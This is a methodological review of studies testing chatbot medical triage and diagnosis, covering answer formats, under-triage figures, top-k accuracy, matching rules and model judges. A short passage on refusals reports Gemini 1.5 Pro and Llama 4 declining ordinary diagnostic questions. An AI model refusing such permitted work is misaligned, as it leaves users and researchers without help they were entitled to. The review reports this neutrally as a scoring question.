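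Ramaswamy and colleagues did not let ChatGPT Health ask questions. Their prompt told it to use only the information in the message and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask for clarification. The instruction to use only the message also discourages web search. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the effect of adding this instruction in a small check, with ten replies per model on two cases, and found no consistent effect. GPT-5.2 went from seven correct replies to five and Gemini 3 Flash from five to six, while two Claude models got all ten right both times. The check varied only the instruction, so it does not show how access to a search engine would affect the results.

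Many models can also reason at length before they answer, but this did not help the two Claude models on the 60 cases. Under the clinician-style instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.7% with extended reasoning and 86.7% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.3% with it and 85.0% without it. The differences were three cases and one case in a single run, so they may be due to chance. Testers should record the reasoning setting and not assume that more reasoning is safer.

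### Forced choice and free text

In forced choice, the chatbot must pick one of several fixed options, such as A for "monitor at home" or D for "go to the emergency department now". The choice is unambiguous and a program can read it, but the letter leaves out any conditions the chatbot would have attached, such as "go now if the pain spreads to your arm". Free-text answers keep these conditions, but an adjudicator then has to decide which level of urgency the advice amounts to.

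Weilnhammer and colleagues compared two answer formats. In one, the prompt defined four levels of urgency and asked for one of them. In the other, it asked only for a one-sentence recommendation, and a language model then assigned the level. Accuracy was 53.2% with the labels and 58.9% with free text, while the share of emergencies recognised was similar, at 94.4% and 96.2%. Two of the researchers also assigned levels to a sample of 240 recommendations. The adjudicating model agreed with them about as often (81.6%) as they agreed with each other (82.6%).

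Some researchers also ask the chatbot how confident it is. In the psychiatric study, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including all those for under-triaged emergencies. ChatGPT Health gave its confidence as a percentage, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that this did not predict whether its advice on a given case was right.

### Under-triage as a measure

For emergencies, the under-triage rate is the share of replies that recommend anything less than emergency care. A study can also report under-triage across all its cases. This gives a much lower figure because the denominator then includes replies to the least urgent cases, which cannot be under-triaged. Readers should therefore check which replies are in the denominator.

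The under-triage rate also means little without the over-triage rate, as the example of iTriage showed. In the psychiatric study, 763 of 786 errors were over-triage, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more (rank correlation −0.73). The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency but differed in how urgent a case had to be to move up a level. A chatbot can therefore lower its under-triage rate by becoming more cautious, without getting better at telling urgent cases from minor ones.

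How far the advice understates the urgency also matters. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports severe under-triage separately. In the psychiatric study, the advice for all 23 under-triaged emergencies was to seek an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. That may be too late, but it is less dangerous than advice to wait for a routine appointment.

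### What the 52% for ChatGPT Health rests on

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory values. They presented each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether there was a barrier to care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. Five team members collected the 960 replies in the app from 9 to 11 January 2026, days after ChatGPT Health launched. The chatbot had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

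Three doctors independently set the reference answers, with high agreement. Half the vignettes had a single correct level of care. ChatGPT Health was right in 66% of replies to these vignettes and did worst on the least and most urgent cases. It recommended more care than necessary in 65% of replies to patients who could have stayed at home, and less than necessary in 52% of replies to emergencies.

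That last figure covers 64 replies to four vignettes describing either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team also tested four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery.

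| Under-triaged replies | Symptoms only | With measurements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 (0%) |
| All six emergencies | 15 of 96 | 18 of 96 | 33 of 192 (17%) |

The under-triage rate was 17% across all six emergencies and 3% (5 of 160) across the five other than asthma. These rates don't measure how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because each depends on which emergencies the researchers included. The 17% is also less reliable because the team ran the textbook cases on 27 January, when OpenAI may already have changed the model.

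The 64 replies also come from only four vignettes, with 16 replies to each, so in the formula for clustered replies n is 64 and m is 16. The four under-triage rates imply a ρ of about 0.62, so the effective sample size is

64 / (1 + 15 × 0.62) ≈ 6.

If all 64 replies were independent, the 95% Wilson interval around 52% would run from 40% to 63%. With an effective sample size of six, it runs from about 20% to 82%. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the four vignettes form two pairs and four are too few to estimate ρ well.

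The study therefore shows a consistent failure on one asthma case, not a general failure rate. The patient is 36, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The version with measurements includes a slightly high blood carbon dioxide level, which the researchers read as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

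Later accounts tend to drop these details. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the press release from the researchers' institution, reports the success on textbook emergencies but also that the tool under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later triage test, cites the figure as 51.6% of "clear emergency vignettes", a phrase that doesn't indicate there were only four.

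### Borderline cases and remarks that play symptoms down

For the other 30 vignettes, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels. About 96% of the 480 replies were within the accepted range, and only three were below it. Most of these vignettes (24 of 30), including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, allowed both "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now". A reply that told such a patient to see a doctor within two days counted as correct, but the same advice for the asthma patient counted as a missed emergency. If the doctors had also accepted both levels for asthma, the reported rate of missed emergencies would have been 16%, all from diabetic ketoacidosis.

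In the borderline cases, the chatbot's advice also changed more often when family or friends had said the symptoms were nothing serious. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this anchoring, because an early suggestion may keep later judgement close to it. The advice differed from that on the unaltered case in 8 of 240 replies (3.3%) without the remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which is larger than the fourfold rise in the raw rates suggests because it compares odds within the same case. Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, although the confidence intervals are too wide to rule one out.

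Such a remark seems mainly to have made the advice less stable, rather than less urgent as one would expect. Of the 40 shifts in advice between versions with and without the remark, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Most shifts stayed within the range that the doctors accepted.

In cases where the single correct level was seeing a doctor within 48 hours or emergency care, the remark did not increase under-triage. The rate was 17.9% without it and 13.4% with it, a difference that chance could explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such remarks have less influence when clinical signs are strong. This may not hold for other models. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original prompts for the ketoacidosis case without measurements, it recommended emergency care in all eight variants without the remark but in only one of the eight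 with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

### Two replications with opposite results

Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspected that the answer format had caused much of the reported under-triage. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested other models through APIs.

The researchers first tested five models on 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a doctor's direction. The models answered the scenarios both with the original study's answer instructions and as plain patient messages with no instructions. Accuracy was 63.6% with the instructions and 70.1% without. For one asthma case, the researchers then changed only the answer format and collected 25 replies per model in each format.

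| Emergency care recommended, one asthma case | Forced choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models scored between 0% and 24% when they had to choose a letter and 100% when they could write freely. Chance cannot explain this difference, but 25 replies to one case cannot show how often the format matters in other cases. Changing only the wording could also remove the failure, since all five models chose emergency care in all five runs when the team cut the same case down to a minimal patient message and kept the forced choice.

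The team then tested six models on the basic variant of each of the 60 original vignettes, in four formats. This time, the models scored slightly lower with patient-style messages and free-text answers (78.7%) than with the original prompt (81.8%).

| Message | Answer | Within the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
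| Original wording, answer instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The 3.1-point gap equals about two of the 60 cases. It came almost entirely from three of the six models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 9.2 points, GPT-5.3 Instant 7.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 3.8, while the other three changed by less than one point. The reported p-value of 0.02 is probably too low, because the test treats the two versions of each scenario as unrelated.

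The last column and the 52% for ChatGPT Health cover the same four emergency vignettes, but they are not directly comparable because the 52% includes all 16 variants. On the basic variants alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four.

### Why the direction reversed

Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the reversal. First, the 17 scenarios were new, and some of the patient messages left out measurements, whereas the rewrites of the 60 vignettes kept every fact. Second, the comparison on the 17 scenarios changed several things at once, because the plain messages dropped both the answer format and a general instruction about the chatbot's role. Third, an adjudicator had to turn free text into a letter. This step helps explain the low free-text scores on the 60 vignettes, but it cannot account for the reversal by itself, since two language models adjudicated the free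 text in both studies.

The effect of adjudication is clearest in the emergencies. For the ketoacidosis patient without measurements, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis, that the patient should check glucose and ketones (the acids involved) immediately and see someone today, and that they should go to the emergency department if the values were high or they could not check. For the asthma patient without measurements, they advised urgent care or the emergency department within hours. The original scale has no level for "today" and goes straight from "within 24 to 48 hours" to "emergency department now". The adjudicators were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often put same-day advice in the 24-to-48-hour category, where it counted as under-triage. They put no free-text reply to these four vignettes in a less urgent category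 than that one.

When the models had to answer the same patient messages with a letter, they chose emergency care for the ketoacidosis patient without measurements in all 12 replies. In free text, one adjudicator had counted three of 12 replies as emergency advice and the other had counted six. The models did badly on the asthma patient without measurements in every format, choosing emergency care in 4 of 12 replies to the original prompt, 2 of 12 with a letter only, and none in free text after the rewrite. Either the models share a weakness here, or the reference answer is too strict. The doctor who reviewed a sample of replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think emergency care was the only defensible answer, but three doctors had set that reference answer, so the question remains open.

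Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show why a model's answers differ between formats, because each format produced a new reply. If a model writes "be seen today" in free text but picks the letter for emergency care, it may have made the same judgement both times, with the nuance lost in the letter. Having to choose a single letter may also have changed the judgement, for instance by pushing the model towards the safest option. The comparison shows that measured accuracy depends on the format, but not that the format, rather than the model, causes the failures. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers argued that natural conversation rescues the models' triage, but they withdraw this as a general claim in the latest version.

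The companion paper *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller models on the same 60 vignettes, in the patient's wording, and examined their internal activity. Answering in free text raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, by 16.7 points but lowered that of Gemma 3 12B by 10.0 and that of Qwen3-8B by 6.7, although the last difference could be due to chance. The researchers could tell almost perfectly from the models' activity while reading a case whether it was an emergency, whichever answer format followed. That signal was weaker when the model chose its answer, and in Qwen3-8B it had vanished. This fits the idea that the format affects how a model turns its reading of a case into an answer. The evidence is only correlational, however, and when the researchers altered the activity linked to the format,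 at most two of the 60 answers changed.

In the companion paper, Gemma 3 4B scored 55.0% with the options in their original order and 69.8% on average when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice. The two larger models' scores barely changed. Shuffling the options is an easy way to check whether a low forced-choice score is partly due to the layout of the answer list.

### The case for a strict format

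Ramaswamy and colleagues defended their method during peer review, before the replications appeared. A reviewer objected that real patients do not write like the prompts and that a chatbot free to answer openly might hedge more. They replied that they wanted to measure the effects of race, gender, barriers to care and the minimising remark, and that differences in writing style would have obscured these effects. A fixed set of options also lets others reproduce the scoring and leaves less to interpretation. They confirmed that they had tested only one prompt template, and they listed the forced choice as a limitation.

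Scoring is a strong argument for having the chatbot answer with a letter, because adjudicators do not have to interpret the reply. In the 60-vignette replication, the two adjudicators disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text replies to patient messages, and they agreed on only 13 of a sample of 24 that included many difficult replies.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argued that error rates would probably be higher with real patients, who give less complete information. Their emergency cases do not clearly support this argument. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 18 of 32 replies when it had measurements and in 15 of 32 when it had only symptoms. The free-text results in the replication could support the argument, but only if same-day advice counts as an error.

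Whether a conditional plan is acceptable depends on what the patient needs from the reply. In the Mount Sinai press release, Ramaswamy described the study's question as whether, in a real emergency, ChatGPT Health will "clearly tell them to go to the emergency room". By that standard, a plan that depends on a ketone test fails if the patient has no test strips and stops reading halfway. *CARE-Bench* makes the related point that ambiguous advice can mislead users in both directions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues see such a plan as a reasonable first turn in a conversation. By their count, 60% of the free-text replies made the urgency depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question, which the patient cannot answer in a single-message test.

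In the second round of review, Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that the emergency figure came from two conditions, mostly asthma, and that the 960 replies could not be treated as 960 independent cases. They do not appear to have published a reply to the replications. According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

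A new study can avoid part of this dispute by including a same-day level in its scale. It can also separate what the model recommends from how the adjudicator scores it, by collecting one free-text reply per case and having doctors and laypeople each choose the level of urgency they think it conveys. Both groups would read the same advice, so any difference between their scores would come from how they interpreted it.

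## Deciding whether a diagnosis counts as correct

Urgency scales have only a few levels, but a chatbot can choose among thousands of diagnoses. Most of these have several names, and the chatbot may offer five diagnoses at once. Researchers have to decide how many of the listed diagnoses to consider, how closely a name must match the reference answer, and who judges the match. Any of these choices can change the reported accuracy by more than ten percentage points, even if the chatbot's replies stay the same.

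### Top-k accuracy

The five invented cases below show how top-k accuracy changes with k, the number of diagnoses counted from the top of the chatbot's list. For each case, the chatbot listed five diagnoses, with the most likely first.

| Case | Reference diagnosis | Chatbot's list | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden severe headache | Subarachnoid haemorrhage | Subarachnoid haemorrhage, migraine, meningitis, neck artery tear, tension headache | 1 |
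| Pain under the right ribs | Acute cholecystitis | Peptic ulcer, biliary colic, gastritis, acute cholecystitis, pancreatitis | 4 |
| Child with earache and fever | Middle ear infection | Middle ear infection, outer ear infection, throat infection, teething, earwax | 1 |
| Swollen, painful calf | Deep vein thrombosis | Muscle strain, deep vein thrombosis, skin infection, burst cyst behind the knee, inflamed surface vein | 2 |
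| Tiredness and weight gain | Underactive thyroid | Depression, sleep apnoea, iron deficiency, diabetes, menopause | None |

The reference diagnosis comes first in two of the five cases, so top-1 accuracy is 40%. Top-3 accuracy is 60% because it also counts the calf case, and top-5 accuracy is 80% because it adds the cholecystitis case.

If an answer counts as correct whenever the right diagnosis appears anywhere in the list, a longer list can never lower a chatbot's score. Suppose a chatbot includes the right diagnosis in its first three for 60% of vignettes and in its first five for 80%. A second chatbot that gave the same first three diagnoses and then stopped would score 60%, while the first would score 80%. To compare chatbots fairly, researchers therefore need to request the same number of diagnoses from each and count the same number when scoring.

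*ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes* (2023) reports results on 52 cases for three list lengths. GPT-4 had the correct diagnosis first in 60% of cases, among its first five in 81% and among its first ten in 83%. The older GPT-3.5 scored 42%, 65% and 73%. It was less accurate at every length, but would appear more accurate if its first ten diagnoses were compared with only GPT-4's first.

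Long lists also make it easier to score well by guessing. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 at most about the first 40 words of each of 50 recent NEJM cases. With so little information, the correct diagnosis was still among its ten suggestions in 42% of cases, but among the first three in only 14% and in first place in 12%. In one case, given only "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", GPT-5 put anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis first. This rare immune attack on the brain was part of the reference answer. Top-1 and top-3 accuracy are also more useful for a symptom checker because few people at home will follow up a tenth suggestion.

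### How closely the name must match

The table shows five rules for matching a reply to the reference answer "subarachnoid haemorrhage". Each listed reply that fails under one rule counts as correct under the next.

| Rule | Counts as correct | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name | Subarachnoid haemorrhage | Subarachnoid bleed |
| Synonym | Subarachnoid bleed | Ruptured brain aneurysm |
| Clinically equivalent | Ruptured brain aneurysm | Brain bleed |
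| Broader category | Brain bleed | Varicose veins |
| Same chapter of the disease classification | Varicose veins | Migraine |

The exact-name rule penalises a chatbot for using everyday words, as a symptom checker should. The chapter rule accepts any diagnosis in the same chapter of ICD-10, the World Health Organization's disease classification, as the vignette's diagnosis. ICD-10 gives each category of disease a letter and two digits (I60 is subarachnoid haemorrhage) and groups the categories into chapters by body system or type of disease. This rule produces absurd matches. For a vignette about subarachnoid haemorrhage, it accepts varicose veins, which are also in the chapter on the circulatory system, but rejects migraine, which any doctor would have considered, because it is in the chapter on the nervous system.

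Chiu, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*, scored the same replies at two levels of strictness. They gave three chatbots 104 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, asked for five diagnoses per case and translated every diagnosis into an ICD-10 code. At least one of GPT-4's suggestions was in the same ICD-10 category as the final diagnosis in 31.7% of cases, and in the same, broader chapter in 71.2%. Even the lower figure is a more lenient measure than accuracy on the exact diagnosis, because GPT-4 had five attempts and a category can cover several related diseases.

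One case in the study shows that matching diagnoses by code can be too strict at one level and too lenient at another. The final diagnosis was a high-grade B-cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Google's Bard suggested a non-Hodgkin lymphoma of unspecified type, which counted as a miss because it has a different category code, even though it belongs to the right family of cancers. At the broader chapter level, Bard's suggestion of liver cancer counted as a match.

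Clinical equivalence is closer to what matters for the patient. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, scored each final diagnosis from 1 to 5 and accepted a 4 or 5 because the patient's care would then stay largely the same. A reply of "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's inner lining, can therefore count as correct even if the reference answer also names the bacterium. However, the adjudicator has to know how doctors treat each condition, and doctors may disagree about treatment.

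Researchers can also report near misses separately. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts suggested diagnoses into correct, too specific, too broad and unrelated. "Glomerulonephritis", an inflammation of the kidney's filters, is too broad when the answer is lupus nephritis, the form caused by lupus. "Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" is too specific when the information so far supports only "respiratory disorder". Readers can then use the separate counts to apply a stricter or looser rule to the same results.

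Strictness also varies between studies that seem to use the same rule. Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro*, used 324 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* and marked incomplete answers wrong. One GPT-4o reply failed because it did not link a clot in the brain's veins to the patient's COVID-19. GPT-4o scored 41%, whereas the older GPT-4 scored 54% in another team's study of the same quiz series. Sonoda and colleagues suggest their strict marking as one reason for the lower score, and note that the journal does not publish criteria for a correct answer.

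### Who judges the match

A single doctor may be unusually strict or lenient, so at least two should judge the replies separately, as with reference answers. They should not know which chatbot wrote which reply, because they might be kinder to one they trust. Sonoda and colleagues had three radiologists agree on each verdict. This probably removed some individual mistakes, but it does not show how often the three disagreed.

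Text matching by computer is fast and gives the same result every time. However, unless it has a good list of synonyms, a program that looks for similar spelling will fail to match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" and will wrongly match "hypothyroidism" with its opposite, "hyperthyroidism".

Language models can recognise synonyms and score thousands of replies, but they may be stricter or more lenient than doctors. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2024) measured this on 1,176 lists of ten diagnoses, which three chatbots had produced from 392 published case reports. Two doctors decided whether each list contained the final diagnosis, without knowing which chatbot had written it, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4 then judged the same lists.

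| | GPT-4: in the list | GPT-4: not in the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: in the list | 636 | 189 | 825 |
| Doctors: not in the list | 21 | 330 | 351 |
| Total | 657 | 519 | 1,176 |

GPT-4 and the doctors agreed on 966 lists, or 82.1%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

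The doctors found the diagnosis in 70.2% of lists and GPT-4 in 55.9%. If the two sets of verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would be "in the list" for 0.702 × 0.559 = 39.2% of lists and "not in the list" for 0.298 × 0.441 = 13.2%. Chance agreement is the sum, 52.4%. With unrounded figures,

κ = (0.8214 − 0.5236) / (1 − 0.5236) = 0.625,

which the study gives as 0.63. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two doctors agreed with each other on 88.8% of lists, with a κ of 0.75.

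GPT-4 was stricter than the doctors, rejecting 189 lists that they accepted and accepting only 21 that they rejected. The chatbots' combined top-10 accuracy is therefore 70% according to the doctors and 56% according to GPT-4. GPT-4 may have rejected more lists because it was given only the final diagnosis and the list, not the case.

Raw agreement between graders can mislead when nearly all replies get the same mark. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, two doctors gave matching marks to 84% of o1-preview's lists of diagnoses and 86% of its plans for further tests. But κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66 for the diagnoses and 0.28 for the test plans. Most of the test plans earned high marks, so two doctors who marked almost everything highly would often have agreed by chance.

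The verbal labels for κ are less informative than the number. Hirosawa and colleagues call 0.63 "fair to good", but the same value is "moderate" on the scale in *Language Artificial Intelligence Models as Pioneers in Diagnostic Medicine*.

### Checking a model judge against doctors

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduces CPC-Bench, a benchmark built from the NEJM case conferences. In its diagnosis task, a system gives ten ranked diagnoses for each of 377 cases. GPT-4.1 then looks for the reference diagnosis in each list and records its rank. To validate this judge, the team ran it on 1,467 lists that three physicians had scored in earlier studies. Measured against the physicians' scores, its accuracy was 86% and its F1 score was 89%. F1 combines the share of lists accepted by GPT-4.1 that the physicians had also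 accepted with the share of lists accepted by the physicians that GPT-4.1 also accepted.

Neither figure corrects for chance, but together they imply a κ of about 0.70, close to what pairs of doctors achieve on this kind of task. An accuracy of 86% still means about 205 wrong verdicts. These would hardly change a chatbot's overall score if half were too strict and half too lenient, but they would lower it by about ten points if they were as lopsided as GPT-4's errors in the study by Hirosawa and colleagues. A validation should therefore report the errors in each direction.

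In the later study, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues tested newer judges on replies to NEJM cases. Physicians had scored the replies from 0 to 5, and scores within one point of each other counted as agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with physicians | κ | Average score given, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another physician | 92% | 0.68 | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 0.65 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.62 | 77% |
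| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 0.56 | 71% |

All three models were stricter than the physicians, though not on every task. On real emergency department cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the physicians best of the three and was slightly more generous than they were. A model that judges one set of cases well therefore needs to be checked again on the next. The researchers found no systematic sign that the models favoured their own replies.

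Further training on replies the physicians had scored raised the agreement of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, with the physicians on the NEJM cases from 82% to 92%. Better prompts did not reliably improve its agreement. A judge trained this way also learns the physicians' leniency. In one case, the reference diagnosis was an abnormal passage between the gullet and the sac around the heart, a complication of treatment for an irregular heartbeat. GPT-5 named only rhythm disorders and an overactive thyroid, but the trained judge gave its answer full marks. The researchers call this verdict borderline.

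Nori and colleagues also found that their judge, OpenAI's o3, was strict. They compared its judgments with doctors' on 56 diagnoses from their best system (κ = 0.70) and 56 from human physicians (κ = 0.87). In four of the five disagreements, the judge rejected a diagnosis that the doctors considered correct. On published case reports, then, an untrained model judge is more likely to understate a chatbot's accuracy than to overstate it.

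A model judge's agreement with doctors is best compared with how well doctors agree with one another on the same replies. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports both. Its automated grader had a κ of 0.86 against the majority of three physicians, while single physicians averaged 0.81 against a reference based on their colleagues' verdicts. However, that grader checked replies against a list of criteria rather than matching a diagnosis. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median κ of 0.78 between model judges and human experts across ten healthcare studies of various tasks.

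Choi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 sort the same 313 pairs of suggested and reference diagnoses. They report a weighted κ of 0.78, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with human raters, because the models could share the same mistakes. The researchers leave a full check by humans to future work.

### Refusals, hedged answers and low ranks

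Chatbots sometimes decline to give a diagnosis. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in six of the 324 radiology cases, on the grounds that an answer would be "irresponsible and potentially harmful", and Sonoda and colleagues counted these as wrong. Excluding them would have raised its score by only about 0.6 points. The effect is larger in a small study. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* (Gjunkshi, Gjunkshi and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on ten exam questions, and Llama 4 refused to answer one of them, even in a new window. It scored 65% with the refusal counted as zero and would have scored 72% with that question excluded.

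Counting refusals as wrong makes sense if a study aims to measure how often users get the right diagnosis. But a refusal that sends someone to a doctor does less harm than a confident wrong answer, so studies should also report the number of refusals separately. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* reports this number even though it was zero out of 100.

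Hedged answers are harder to score. "This could be gallstones or a stomach ulcer" would pass under top-3 accuracy if either is right. On the scale that Nori and colleagues used, a correct diagnosis alongside an unrelated one gets a 3 and counts as wrong. The order of diagnoses in a free-text reply can also mislead, because a cautious chatbot may start with the most dangerous possibility rather than the most likely one. Asking for a ranked list is safer. If the reply is an essay, someone has to extract the list before scoring it. Buckley, Conci and colleagues used a language model to do this for their own diagnostic system, which writes in prose, but that adds another step where errors can occur.

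A chatbot may also name the right condition but rank it low. In the *Superhuman performance* study, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases but put it first in only 52%. Gjunkshi and colleagues gave two points for a correct final diagnosis and one if it appeared only among the alternatives. Llama 4 scored 13 of 20 points (65%) by putting the correct diagnosis first in six cases and among the alternatives in one. That score is the average of its top-1 accuracy (60%) and the share of cases where it named the diagnosis at all (70%). The two separate figures are more informative than the average because they show whether the chatbot missed the diagnosis or misjudged how likely it was. Judging the rest of the list requires scoring the whole differential.

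### What a paper should state

Two general guidelines cover the reporting of such studies: the CHART statement, a 12-item checklist for research on chatbot health advice that Huo and colleagues (2025) published, and MI-CLEAR-LLM, which Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) updated in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*. To interpret a figure for diagnostic accuracy, a reader needs at least the following:

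- The value of k, how many diagnoses the prompt asked for, and top-1 accuracy alongside any longer list.
- The matching rule, with examples of near misses that did and did not count, and whether the researchers fixed it before they saw the replies.
- Who judged the matches, whether they knew which chatbot had written each reply, and whether they saw the case.
- How often the adjudicators agreed, as a percentage and as κ, with the counts behind both.
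- For a model judge, its version and prompt, its agreement with doctors on a sample of the same replies, and how many of its errors were too strict or too lenient.
- The number of refusals, missing replies and hedged answers, and how each affected the score.

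## What chatbots score on complete cases, compared with doctors, laypeople and older apps

When a short vignette contains everything needed for the answer, most chatbots tested since 2023 have put the right diagnosis first in at least 80% of cases. Doctors do about as well on such cases, and older apps do much worse. Chatbots make more mistakes when judging urgency, and laypeople's scores are closer to theirs on that task. The table lists the main diagnosis results by date. Results are directly comparable only if they are based on the same cases and scoring rule.

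| Year | System | Cases | Where the right diagnosis had to be | Score | Others on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Older apps, average | 45 | First | 34.0% | Doctors 72.1% |
| 2023 | GPT-3 | 48 | Among the first three | 88% | Doctors 96%, laypeople 54% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 45 (as in 2016) | First | 97.8% | Doctors 91.1% |
| 2024 | Avey, an app | 400 | First | 67.5% | Doctors 61.2% |
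| 2024 | August, a health chatbot | 400 (as for Avey) | First | 81.8% | No new comparison |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, average | 48 (as for GPT-3) | First | 86.8% | No new comparison |
| 2024 | The same three | 48 | Among the first three | 98.6% | No new comparison |
| 2025 | Eight chatbots, average | 48 (as for GPT-3) | First | 89.8% | No new comparison |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, best of four chatbots | 10 | First | 100% | None |
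| 2026 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 | 40 eye emergencies | Full marks for the diagnosis | 85%, 80%, 87.5% | None |

### Doctors as a yardstick

*The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* (2023) tested GPT-4 on Semigran's 45 vignettes. GPT-4 got 44 right and doctors got 41, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.38).

Some of the doctors' mistakes came from suspecting rare conditions. They diagnosed recurrent mouth ulcers as Behçet disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and constipation as intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides into the next. They also did worse on regional diseases such as Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. A doctor who has never worked where such a disease occurs may not think of it, whereas a chatbot's training text covers many regions.

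Semigran's team had already compared doctors with apps on the same vignettes in 2016. According to Hammoud, the doctors put the right diagnosis first in 72.1% of cases and the apps in 34.0%. The doctors' score on the same 45 cases rose by 19 points between the two studies. This is more likely due to which doctors took part and how strictly the researchers matched their answers than to doctors improving that much. GPT-4 looks clearly better than the doctors of 2016 and about as good as those of 2023, but unlike the doctors, it may have been trained on these much-reused cases.

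### One set of 48 vignettes from 2023 to 2025

Three teams have used another set of 48 vignettes, which makes changes in chatbots easier to track. Each vignette has fewer than 50 words of plain language. The set has 12 vignettes for each of four levels of care: emergency care, a doctor within a day, a doctor within a week, and self-care. Two doctors on the original team set the reference answers.

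That team tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT and continues whatever text it receives. The researchers prompted it 47 times per case, each time placing a different solved vignette before the case, and took the three most frequent diagnoses as its answer. These included the right diagnosis in 42 of 48 cases (88%). The researchers also tested 5,000 US adults, who read one vignette each and could search the internet, and 21 primary care doctors, who answered without searching. The laypeople had the right diagnosis among their first three in 54% of cases and the doctors in 96%.

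For urgency, the researchers merged the four levels into two, based on whether the patient needed care the same day. GPT-3 was right in 71% of cases, the laypeople in 74% and the doctors in 91%. Laypeople with a search engine were about as good as GPT-3 at deciding how soon to get help, but much worse at naming the illness.

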